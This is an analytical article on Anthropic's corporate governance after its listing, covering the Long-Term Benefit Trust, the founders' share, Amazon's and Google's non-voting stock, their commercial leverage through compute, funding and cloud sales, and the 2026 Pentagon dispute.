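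The companies had set out their defence in 2024, when the CMA was investigating. Google said Anthropic was free to use other cloud providers and did so, and that Google did not demand exclusive rights to its technology. Amazon said it had no board role and that Anthropic used several clouds. Anthropic said none of its partnerships reduced the independence of its governance or its freedom to work with others.

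This is a good answer to the charge that Amazon or Google controls Anthropic, and the CMA's review of Google's partnership largely supports it. It is a weaker answer to Khan, because an investor can have a conflict of interest without controlling the company. Even without a vote at Anthropic, Google could, for example, give its own models priority when chips are scarce.

Anthropic partly agrees with her in its prospectus. It describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distributors and competitors at once, and calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and tend to list every risk they can think of, so the passage does not prove that any harm has occurred. But it goes further than Anthropic's public statements in 2024, which stressed the company's independence and said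 little about conflicts.

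## How the terms fit with the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' share

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' company can decide who fills the other three seats. Votes would therefore be less useful to Amazon and Google than if stockholders chose the whole board. An investor that wanted real control would have to weaken or remove the Trust, so it is important who can do that.

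### Who chooses the seven directors

The Trust's power over the board grew in stages. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors. It was due to get a second seat and then a third as time passed or as Anthropic raised certain sums, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the law professor John Morley and colleagues on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The board has since grown to seven directors, so a majority now takes four seats.

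By April 2026 the Trust had apparently filled all four of its board seats. The other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who are Anthropic's chief executive and president, and Yasmin Razavi, who held the voting preferred stockholders' seat. Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, stepped down in May, and the trustees had still not replaced him in early October, as loops pointed out.

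The vacancy weakened the Trust because it left six directors, who could split three against three. The charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If Razavi had sided with the Amodeis, they could have won a vote against every director the Trust had chosen.

| Who fills the seats | Before the listing | After the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Trust, through Class T | 4 | 4 |
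| Common stockholders | 2 | None separately |
| Voting preferred stockholders | 1 | None |
| The general vote, in which the founders' company has a majority | None | 3 |

Amazon and Google elected no directors under either arrangement. Only investors with voting preferred stock lost anything at the listing, because their stock became common stock and they no longer had a separate board seat.

That seat once carried more power than a single vote. Under earlier versions of the charter, loops notes, certain decisions needed approval from either 61 percent of the directors or the preferred stockholders' director. On a board of seven, 61 percent means five directors, so the Trust's four could not have made those decisions alone. A confidential agreement listed those decisions. By September 2026 the charter no longer contained this rule, although loops thought the investors' rights agreement probably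 still gave the director some powers.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's power over the board. Such a company does not need a fully independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to let one of its founders, Daniela Amodei, sit on the committee and help pick candidates, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026.

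### The trustees and what they can do

The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees elect new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) explained this process in January, when the trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Investors have no role in the process, but the company's management can comment on candidates.

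The trust had four trustees and one empty seat when Anthropic filed for its listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Cuéllar was no longer a trustee.

Anthropic (2026) said when it announced Bernanke's appointment that trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its investors. They therefore have no financial reason to favour the two companies that own most of the Class N stock. On expertise, Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the list of members partly supports this view. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected Anthropic's stock market listing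 to put increasing pressure on the structure.

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors. They can also give advice, but according to Anthropic's registration statement, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They do not approve individual models or contracts.

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes a Trust that can stop company decisions. This seems to conflict with the description above, but both can be right if the Trust stops decisions through the board. Four directors can vote down a proposal, and the trustees can replace directors who ignore the company's public purpose. But a director owes loyalty to Anthropic, not to the trustees, and may refuse to do what they want.

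The trustees need advance notice to use this power in time, and Anthropic's charter requires it to notify them before certain actions. In the September 2026 version, according to loops, these included transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of Anthropic's shares. Handing a very capable model to a cloud company might have required notice, depending on what counts as a transfer. Notice doesn't give the trustees a veto, so if they objected, they would have to persuade their directors to stop the deal.

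Amazon's right to hear first about a change of control, if it survived the listing, resembles this arrangement. Amazon and the trustees might learn of a proposed sale at about the same time. Amazon could then make an offer, but the directors the trustees elected would have the most votes on whether to accept it.

### How the founders' share works

In the registration statement, Anthropic justified giving the founders' company a majority by calling its members "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as the Reuters report on Ya Libnan noted. New stock does not dilute the Class F share's 50.1 percent, so the founders can raise money from the public, or let Amazon convert its notes, without losing their majority.

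Lichtenberg calculated that a founder could sell or give away 98 percent of his or her shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. For now, the founders also have ordinary shares, which bring their total to about 61 percent of the general vote. Dario Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies that Rijo found in the exhibits.

No founder can use the Class F share alone. If a majority of the founders still in the company cannot agree, the share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the Class A votes split 60 to 40 in favor of a candidate, the Class F votes do too. The Class A stockholders would therefore decide the outcome when the founders disagree, and the founders hold about a fifth of the Class A votes.

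Amazon and Google would gain nothing from such a deadlock, since only Class A votes count. If both had sold all their current shares by then, the buyers would hold about 32 percent of the Class A stock and have the same percentage of the influence over the decision. That is about twice the influence they would have when the founders agree.

The Class F share lapses if the number of founders still at the company stays below three for 90 days. Five of the seven would have to leave. If the fifth left on 1 March 2027 and nobody returned, the founders' majority would end around 30 May. The registration statement describes the founders as the "initial" members, which suggests that other people could join. But the test, as Lichtenberg describes it, is based on the number of founders, so new members would not prevent the share from lapsing.

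The board's directors would then also be divided into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. American companies once widely used such staggered boards to defend against hostile takeovers, according to KSL. If the three seats outside the Trust's control were spread across the groups, even a stockholder with most of the Class A votes would need three annual elections to fill them all, and would still have only a minority of the board.

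### The old fail-safe

From the start, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under fail-safe provisions described in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained seats. Trustees could also agree changes with the board or with the stockholders. Anthropic called the Trust experimental when it set it up and wanted a way to correct mistakes. The Harvard article presented the fail-safe as a protection for stockholders against the trustees.

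Neither account gave the percentage. In 2024 *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the omission made it impossible to tell whether the Trust had any real power. If the threshold was low, a few large stockholders, most obviously Amazon and Google, might be able to reach it. Outsiders knew that the two companies had invested billions of dollars, but not how much of Anthropic they owned or which shares counted toward the threshold.

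The worry was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Anthropic's charter later answered most of it.

| Period | How stockholders could override the Trust without its consent | Did non-voting stock count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until November 2025 | 75 percent of the voting power, or a second route through founders and preferred stockholders | Not towards the 75 percent |
| From November 2025, under the same charter | 85 percent of the voting power, as one of the routes | Not towards the 85 percent |
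| September 2026 charter | No route in the charter | Does not arise |
| After the listing | Founders and employees acting together | No known role for Class N |

The 75 percent figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated summary of the charter, so it is weaker evidence than the charter. However, the summary is consistent with AI Lab Watch's analysis that the count left out non-voting preferred stock, so neither Amazon nor Google could help reach either threshold.

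Amazon and Google could not vote their non-voting shares against the Trust, but excluding those shares from the threshold made it somewhat easier for the other stockholders to act against it, because they needed a smaller part of the company to reach the threshold. If non-voting shares made up a quarter of Anthropic's stock and every other share had one vote, 75 percent of the votes would represent about 56 percent of all the stock, and 85 percent would represent about 64 percent.

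The second route depended on majorities among the founders and the preferred stockholders, and it is unclear from the summary whether non-voting preferred stock counted toward the stockholder majority. It would not have counted if that majority was measured by votes. Even if it did count, Amazon and Google would have needed the founders' support, so they could not have used this route to impose a change on Anthropic's leaders.

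### Who can change the Trust now

By September 2026 Anthropic had amended its charter again, in preparation for the listing. According to loops, the new version let Class T become ordinary common stock only with the consent of both the Trust and a supermajority of several classes of stock. Any way of removing the Trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still confidential.

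The class vote that protects Class N from harmful charter amendments also protects Class T. The other stockholders could not delete the Trust's right to elect directors without its consent, because the Trust owns the only Class T share. The board would also have to propose the amendment, and the Trust elects most of the board. Anyone trying to get around the trustees would need a power that already existed in the share terms or the trust agreement.

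The founders and employees, acting together, can apparently overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz concluded this from Anthropic's registration statement, which includes the trust agreement, as Exhibit 99.1, and the agreement for the founders' company. That conclusion fits Popular AI's description of Class E, the employees' stock, which votes on specified protections. Presumably the founders' company and the Class E holders must each approve an override.

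It is unclear what majority of employees an override would take, whether ordinary Class A stockholders would take part, and whether an override could end the Trust or only change its rules. The size of the majority matters because a simple majority of employees would be much easier for the founders to assemble than, say, 85 percent. Employees lose their Class E stock when they join a rival, which presumably also keeps competitors from collecting those votes.

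Amazon's and Google's shares can count towards an override only if the trust agreement expressly gives them a role, because Delaware law does not require a Class N vote to change the Trust if the terms of Class N stay the same. Such a role would be strange, since Anthropic excluded non-voting stock from the old fail-safe, but only the amendment clause can rule it out.

The trustees may also not be entirely free in choosing directors. The September charter referred to a "Voting Agreement" that the Trust had joined, and loops thought it might oblige the Trust to elect directors in certain ways. Start-ups commonly use voting agreements to promise board seats to particular stockholders, and usually end them when they go public. It isn't known who else was a party to this one, but Amazon and Google had little reason to be, since they held no voting stock.

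Anthropic has also prepared for the possible loss of the Class T share. KSL reports that directors would have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose" even if someone not committed to its mission obtained the share. Those legal duties would remain, but the share's new owner would choose most of the directors who interpret them.

### Who can enforce the trust agreement

Enforcing a trust, as opposed to changing it, means asking a court to make the trustees follow its existing rules. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can do this. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which exists to achieve an aim and has no beneficiaries with a personal claim, so its founding agreement has to specify who may enforce it.

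According to the Harvard article, Anthropic could enforce the agreement, and so could groups of stockholders who had held "a sufficient percentage of the company's equity for a sufficient period of time". The post on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted this passage as one of the things its author could not interpret. The provision might have given stockholders a modest right to sue, or it might have let them effectively take over the Trust.

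For Amazon and Google, the important word is "equity", which in finance ordinarily means ownership with or without votes, and so includes non-voting shares. Under Delaware law, a stockholder's right to sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty similarly depends on the size of the holding, regardless of its votes. If the trust agreement uses "equity" in this sense, both companies could easily have a large enough stake.

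The holding period might affect Google and Amazon differently. Google has owned shares since late 2022. Amazon mostly held notes until 2026, and a note does not normally count as equity until it converts. Under a three-year requirement, for example, Google could qualify now, but Amazon could not until about 2029. The agreement might also restart the holding period at the listing, when preferred stock became Class N stock, which would exclude both companies for a while.

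It is unclear whether Amazon and Google count as eligible stockholders, because the word "equity" comes from a 2023 description, and the contract may define eligibility more narrowly or may have changed since. They would be eligible if the definition is based on all outstanding capital stock, but not if it is based on voting stock.

Even on the generous reading, they could only bring a case, and a court would decide it. The court might act if a trustee secretly took money from a competitor, or if the trustees refused for years to fill a seat. It would be unlikely to order the trustees to elect an Amazon executive.

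According to the Harvard article, trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. A stockholder could therefore claim that trustees who ignored profit entirely had broken this duty. But the duty leaves plenty of room for judgment, and trustees who could show that they had considered both aims would be in a strong position. The threat of a lawsuit might still make them more careful to record their reasons.

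### If Amazon and Google oppose a delayed release

Suppose in 2027 Anthropic postpones a new model for six months because it found a danger in testing. Amazon and Google both sell Claude through their clouds and would lose revenue while customers waited or bought something else. They agree the delay is too long.

Amazon's and Google's shares give them no way to reverse a decision about when to release a model. Management and the board make that decision, and stockholders of any class have no general right to vote on it. Amazon and Google could not vote against the directors afterwards. They also could not put a proposal about release policy on the ballot themselves, because the SEC rule on stockholder proposals requires the proposer to hold shares that can vote on the matter.

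They could complain to management, under their consultation rights if those still exist, and write to the trustees. The trustees have no authority over strategy, so they could not order a release. They could replace their directors with more impatient ones, but that would be a drastic step for a body whose job is to protect the mission.

A lawsuit over the directors' balancing duty would probably fail because the directors could point to a documented risk. Amazon and Google might get more bargaining power from their commercial contracts than from their stock.

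### If the founders' share lapses

If five founders had left and the 90 days had passed, the Class A stockholders would decide the general vote, and with it three of the seven board seats. The Trust would still elect the other four directors, because Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz's expectation that the Trust will then run Anthropic follows from this majority.

Amazon and Google would still have no vote for directors if Class F disappeared, even though the votes of every Class A stockholder would then matter. Nothing in the published terms turns Class N into voting stock when Class F is gone.

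The companies' ability to create votes by selling their shares would also matter more. Buyers of both companies' current holdings would have about 32 percent of the general vote. If Amazon had also sold all the stock it could get by converting its notes, the buyers' total would be about 40 percent, assuming no other Class N stock was sold. A single buyer with a block of that size could win contested seats at meetings where many small investors did not vote.

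Amazon could not keep such votes by selling to a subsidiary, but it might find a legally independent buyer that shared its interests. Even that buyer could fill only the three seats outside the Trust's control, and staggered elections would make it take longer to do so.

The lapse might also make the Trust harder to override. If an override needs the founders' company and employees to act together, the end of Class F would remove one of the two groups. The override power might then disappear, making the trustees more secure, or pass to the Class A stockholders. If it passed to them, people who bought shares from Amazon and Google could vote on the Trust's future, but Amazon and Google could not.

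### If a charter change harms Class N

Amazon and Google have the most formal power when someone tries to change the terms of their own stock. For example, Anthropic might worry about large blocks of votes appearing on the market and want Class N shares to stay non-voting after a sale. That change would remove a right that supports the shares' resale price.

The Trust's directors could help propose the amendment, and the founders' company could pass it in the general vote. But Amazon and Google, which together hold about 65 percent of Class N, could reject it in the class vote.

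Their real share of that vote is probably larger, because Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares and Delaware generally does not let a company vote its own stock through a subsidiary. If the fund's shares do not count, Amazon has about 40 percent of the Class N votes and Google about 37 percent. Either could then block the change without the other, with only modest help from partners such as Microsoft or Nvidia.

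Amazon could eventually veto changes to the Class N shares on its own. If it converted all its notes and kept the shares, it would have about 55 percent of the Class N votes, again without the fund's shares. It could not use this veto against a safety policy, a new chief executive or a trustee.

However, if Anthropic badly wanted to amend Class N's terms, Amazon might ask for something unrelated in exchange for agreeing, such as better terms for selling Claude. Anthropic can avoid this by leaving Class N's terms alone.

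### If someone proposes to dissolve the Trust

Suppose a group of investors decides that the Trust is holding down Anthropic's profits and calls for its abolition. Amazon and Google could support the campaign in public or in private, but they could not put the proposal to a stockholder vote themselves, and their shares would not count in an ordinary stockholder vote on it.

Dissolving the Trust would be fairly simple if the trustees agreed, since the Trust could consent to losing its own powers. If they refused, those seeking to dissolve it would need support from the founders and employees. Amazon and Google would have no class vote on the matter, because dissolving the Trust would not change the terms of Class N.

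A merger could also eliminate Class T, because Delaware's class vote on harmful amendments does not normally extend to mergers. But the board has to approve a merger first, and the Trust elects four of its seven members. Trustees who learned of the plan in advance could replace any of their directors who supported it.

If "equity" in the trust agreement includes non-voting shares, Amazon and Google might be able to go to court to enforce the Trust's rules. This would help them more if they wanted to save the Trust than if they wanted it gone. For instance, they could argue that the trustees had agreed to abolish it for improper reasons.

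If the Trust were abolished and its four seats passed to the general vote, the founders' company would elect all seven directors. So while Class F exists, Amazon and Google have little to gain from removing the Trust unless they expect the founders to treat them better than the trustees do.

### Who gains most from the arrangement

Anthropic argues that the structure protects its mission from financial pressure. The formal terms for the two largest outside owners largely support this claim. The Trust would have been weaker if the holders of 28 percent of the stock could have voted on its future alongside other impatient investors.

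*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and influenced by investors. It suggests that the need to raise money and keep up with competitors drives decisions more than formal safety structures do. The charge of opacity is somewhat weaker now that Anthropic has filed the trust agreement. However, the concern about money remains, because even directors who own no shares have to raise funds for the next model.

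The stronger objection is that the founders gained more from the listing than the trustees did. The Trust still has four seats, while the founders, who used to depend on the common stockholders for two seats, now have the votes to fill three. The founders can also overrule the Trust with the employees' help, but the trustees have no equivalent power over the Class F share.

The trustees still have substantial power, because their directors are a majority of the board and a board can dismiss a chief executive. If they dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders could not use the Class F share to put him back, because it does not vote on the four Class T directors. They would have to seek the employees' support, and the outcome would depend on whether they got it. Employees who sided with the founders would have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's employees could only threaten to resign when their board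 dismissed Sam Altman.

Amazon's and Google's lack of votes makes little difference to that contest, because Class F gives the founders a majority anyway. The restriction helps the Trust more once Class F lapses. With voting shares, the two companies would then have had a say on the three other directors and perhaps on the Trust itself. But Class N does not stop buyers of the stock from voting, so if Amazon or Google sells, the trustees may one day have to deal with large voting stockholders.

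## Levers outside the share terms: computing capacity, future money and sales channels

Amazon and Google cannot vote on Anthropic's affairs, but Anthropic runs Claude partly on their chips, can still draw on money they have promised, and makes many of its sales through their clouds. Either company could try to use that dependence to influence a decision. Whether a threat would work depends on what the contracts allow and how much the company would itself lose by carrying it out.

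### Computing capacity

Anthropic has promised to pay each of its three large cloud suppliers a minimum amount "regardless of actual usage". The table follows the amended registration statement of 2 November 2026, as summarised in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The amendment replaced the figure of $114.5 billion for Google given in reports from October.

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year |
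| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. It can end either agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

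Anthropic has given up most of a customer's usual leverage over its suppliers, the threat to leave. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. At that pace, its minimum commitments to Google and Amazon come to about 41 percent of a year's revenue, and the dollar amount would stay the same if sales fell by half.

The contracts also restrict the suppliers. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's computing capacity, it would almost certainly breach the agreement. Anthropic could sue for damages and, if Amazon did not restore the service, withdraw from the rest of the $110 billion commitment. A sudden cut-off is therefore the least likely way for either company to apply pressure.

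Delay is a more realistic danger. Cloud companies hand over new capacity in blocks as they finish data centres, and they have some freedom to decide who gets the next block. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may put their own needs or those of other customers first, "including competitors in which they have invested", as Lichtenberg reported.

Suppose Amazon finishes a large data centre in 2028, and both Anthropic and OpenAI want its chips. Unless Amazon has already promised them to Anthropic, it can give them to OpenAI without breaching any agreement. Even if it has promised them, the contract might allow a delay of a few weeks. Microsoft's agreement lets Anthropic cancel blocks of capacity that never arrive, but the published accounts mention no such right against Amazon or Google, and no penalties for late delivery.

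How much a delay would cost the supplier would depend on the chip market. Amazon earns money from a block only after handing it over, but when chips are scarce it can quickly rent them to another customer. If there were too many chips, it might be left with idle equipment and would find Anthropic's business much harder to replace. Control over capacity therefore gives the supplier the most leverage in a shortage, when Anthropic would also find it hardest to get chips elsewhere.

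Anthropic's main protection is that it uses several suppliers. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD, and Anthropic manages them "as a single, fungible pool" (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). If Amazon delivered late, Anthropic could move some work to Google's chips. A developer whose models ran on only one kind of chip would first have to rewrite a lot of software.

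Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, makes a similar point in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. He thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it has spread its computing across several companies. But he distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that already has power and permits. Only the second kind would help Anthropic in the first months of a dispute.

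Some of Anthropic's alternative capacity is also less secure than the capacity it rents from Amazon and Google. It has agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX for about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once all of them are available. That is slightly more than the average annual minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

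SpaceX develops the competing Grok models, so it has its own reasons to want the chips back. If it cancelled, Anthropic would need Amazon and Google more, and both would gain bargaining power without doing anything.

### The money still to come

Google has promised Anthropic another $10 billion and Amazon another $15 billion. Anthropic held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and expected about $117 billion more from the listing and the private sale. The $25 billion promised by Google and Amazon is only about a tenth of that total.

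Anthropic has also spent little of what it has raised. Mowshowitz calculated that it had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion, and he put its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion. A threat to withhold the next instalment would be an inconvenience in late 2026, though it could have endangered the company in 2023.

The money could matter again if Anthropic's growth stopped. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, and its computing and infrastructure commitments total $895.4 billion. It can pay for the first year from its reserves, but it needs much higher revenue to pay the rest. At the first year's rate, $25 billion would cover about four months of payments.

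Anthropic can ask for Google's money until December 2030. Access depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions in agreements with other computing suppliers. Anthropic has exceeded the revenue targets so far, Zinner notes, but Google can defer the funding that depends on them. If revenue collapsed in 2028, Anthropic might therefore no longer qualify for the $10 billion when it badly needed it.

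The targets, which are still secret, give Google some influence only if Anthropic might miss them. Anthropic might then ask Google to relax the terms, and Google could ask for something in return.

Amazon's $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion, each linked to computing capacity, but published accounts differ on who has to meet the conditions. Zinner describes them as milestones for Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors, using Amazon's quarterly report, says Amazon meets them by delivering capacity. If Cape Fear Advisors is right, Amazon could delay the money by slowing its own construction, and Anthropic would get both the chips and the cash late.

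Anthropic (2026) announced that its offering had closed on 20 November 2026, so Amazon's promise probably expires around 20 May 2029. Amazon could in theory wait until then, but slow construction would also delay Anthropic's rent, which averages $11 billion a year even at the minimum.

Amazon is meant to receive shares when Anthropic draws the $15 billion, but any amount that would take Amazon above its 12 percent ownership cap stays as interest-free notes. Amazon is already almost at the cap, so Anthropic could borrow most of the money without paying interest, though it might have to issue shares for the notes later.

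Zinner also reports that each investor can waive its own cap. Google's 14.99 percent cap is therefore no stricter than Amazon's, and Anthropic cannot rely on either to limit an investor's stake.

### Sales through the clouds

Many companies buy Claude through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of directly from Anthropic. Sales through these cloud marketplaces provided 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes put the share at 48 percent for the first half of the year, so it must have fallen to about 40 percent in the third quarter.

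Forty-four percent of nine months' revenue is about $14.6 billion. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's fee as a cost, as Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. If a customer paid $100 and the fee were $20, for example, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue but receive $80. The 44 percent therefore somewhat overstates how much of Anthropic's money comes from these sales. It also combines three clouds, and no published figure gives Amazon's or Google's sales separately.

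A cloud company could remove Claude from its marketplace, or it could take milder steps, such as asking for a higher fee, delaying new versions of Claude, or telling its salespeople to recommend the company's own model first. The change in sales recommendations could start within days. The published accounts do not describe how much notice a cloud company must give before it changes its fees or stops selling Claude, so it is unclear how far the contracts restrict these steps.

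Some customers would not buy Claude elsewhere if their cloud provider stopped offering it. Large companies often promise to spend a certain amount with a cloud provider each year, and purchases in its marketplace usually count towards that amount. They may also have spent months checking that the provider meets their security rules. A bank in this position might switch to another model in the same marketplace even if it slightly preferred Claude.

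Anthropic has two protections. It pays each cloud company a fee but contracts directly with these customers, so it knows who they are and can offer to supply them another way. It also sells Claude in all three of the largest clouds, so if Amazon removed Claude, some customers would move to Google or Microsoft. Amazon would also lose its fees and some of its income from running the model, so removal would probably hurt it more than it helped.

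Promoting a competing model is much cheaper and harder to detect. Anthropic's prospectus says the arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". If, for example, Google saw that an insurer was paying $20 million a year for Claude through Google's cloud, it could offer the insurer Gemini for $15 million. The contract may forbid this use of the information, but Anthropic would struggle to prove a violation.

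This is ordinary competition more than pressure on Anthropic's decisions, since Google would gain from it whatever Anthropic did. It becomes a lever only if Google offers to stop, or threatens to start, to get something else. No published document describes such an offer.

### Selling the shares

An investor without votes can still sell its shares, and if Amazon or Google announced a quick sale, Anthropic's share price would probably fall sharply. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are about 1.7 times the number Anthropic sold in its public offering, including the underwriters' extra shares, and Google's holding is about 1.6 times that number.

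The lock-ups prevent a large sale for several months, as does the waiting period on the stock Google bought at the listing. After these end, the published terms do not appear to stop either company from selling, though the usual ban on insider trading still applies.

A lower share price would do Anthropic some damage, though it would not take cash from the company. Anthropic pays employees partly in stock, and some might leave for a competitor if their shares lost a third of their value. The company would also have to issue more shares to raise the same amount of money. These effects would take months to build and would be weaker if other investors saw the sale as a chance to buy cheaply.

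A threat to sell a large number of shares is not very convincing, because the seller would get less for them. Selling slowly makes more sense, and it also lets Amazon convert more notes, because each sale makes room under its cap.

Selling the shares gradually would still change the relationship. Amazon and Google currently lose money on their shares if they harm Anthropic. An investor that had sold everything would no longer have that reason for restraint, but would still supply chips and sell Claude. Either company might therefore be a greater threat to Anthropic after selling its shares than it is now.

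### Funding competitors

Neither company has to choose between Anthropic and its competitors. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, $15 billion at first and the rest when OpenAI met certain conditions. The full sum would be nearly three times the roughly $18 billion Amazon has put into Anthropic. OpenAI also agreed to use about two gigawatts of capacity based on Trainium, the chip Amazon supplies to Anthropic.

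Evidently, either Amazon's contracts with Anthropic allowed this investment or Anthropic consented to it. The investment gives Amazon a second large customer for its chips, so Amazon can more easily let Anthropic wait if a data centre is late or Anthropic asks for better terms. Anthropic can understand this without a threat from Amazon.

Amazon put another $10 billion into Anthropic between April and June 2026, soon after its investment in OpenAI was announced. It seems to be backing both companies because it benefits if either succeeds. There is no evidence that Amazon invested in OpenAI to put pressure on Anthropic.

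Google has less need to fund an outside competitor, because it develops Gemini itself. Its parent, Alphabet, also owns part of SpaceX and so has a stake in Grok. The greater risk for Anthropic is probably Google's own need for TPUs, since Gemini and Claude can run on the same ones and Google decides how many to keep.

### What Amazon and Google would lose

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic were worth about $308 billion at the offering price, so both companies have a strong reason not to harm Anthropic. The table includes the shares that Amazon could still receive for its notes.

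| | Amazon | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares held, at $83 each | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Further shares from notes, at $83 each | $128 billion | None |
| Minimum payments from Anthropic | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Loss in value if the stock falls by 10 percent | About $29 billion | About $15 billion |

The contracts also matter to the cloud businesses. Sean calculated that Amazon's $110 billion equals about 19 percent of the $578 billion in future sales that its cloud division had under contract at the end of September. Anthropic is also the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). If Anthropic got into serious trouble, Amazon would lose its best evidence that the chips can compete with Nvidia's.

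Anthropic would suffer too if one of these relationships broke down. Before the listing, PitchBook warned that a pullback by Amazon or Google would affect Anthropic's revenue and ownership at the same time.

This shared interest protects Anthropic from some kinds of pressure better than others, and it does little to discourage Amazon from taking a larger part of Anthropic's profit. If Amazon charged Anthropic an extra $500 million a year in marketplace fees, it would lose roughly $100 million a year through its shares and notes, because its financial interest in Anthropic is about a fifth. It would still be about $400 million a year better off.

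But if the argument became public and frightened other customers, Anthropic's stock might fall. A 1 percent fall would cost Amazon about $2.9 billion, roughly what the extra $400 million a year would add up to over seven years. The stakes therefore discourage open conflict much more than they discourage hard bargaining in private, which also leaves less evidence for outsiders to find.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

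The best-documented test of the investors' influence came in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which could stop the military's suppliers from using Claude. President Trump told federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology.

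*Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) notes that the military contract was worth only about $200 million, roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue. The label was a much greater threat, because many of Anthropic's business customers also work for the Pentagon.

Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also sells cloud services to the military, and Anthropic had done its classified work through Amazon's cloud. When Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth, Anthropic came up and Jassy declined to take its side. Albergotti learned this second-hand from two people who had been briefed on the meeting. Amazon would not comment.

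Jassy also discussed the dispute with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Jassy's comments have not become public. He may have urged a compromise, offered help, or only asked what would happen next.

More is known about the investors as a group. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Investors told Anthropic they supported it but wanted a settlement, and the discussions focused on avoiding a ban that would cover every Pentagon contractor. Some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

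The reports do not describe any investor telling Anthropic to give up its two exceptions or threatening to withhold money, chips or sales. Some investors thought Amodei could not give in even if he wanted to, because he would lose the support of employees and of customers drawn to Anthropic by his position.

The six Anthropic investors Mathews spoke to were also divided. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap disagreed with the company's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost Anthropic money. None of the six spoke for Amazon or Google, and Mathews expected the largest investors to have more influence than the roughly 270 others.

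Amazon offered some indirect support through a trade group. On 4 March the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, wrote a letter expressing concern about using the supply-chain label in a contract dispute. The letter did not mention Anthropic, and it committed Amazon to much less than a statement from the company itself would have.

Amazon's public silence may not mean much. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make the administration angrier, and another said Anthropic had asked it to say nothing. Amazon may have received the same request.

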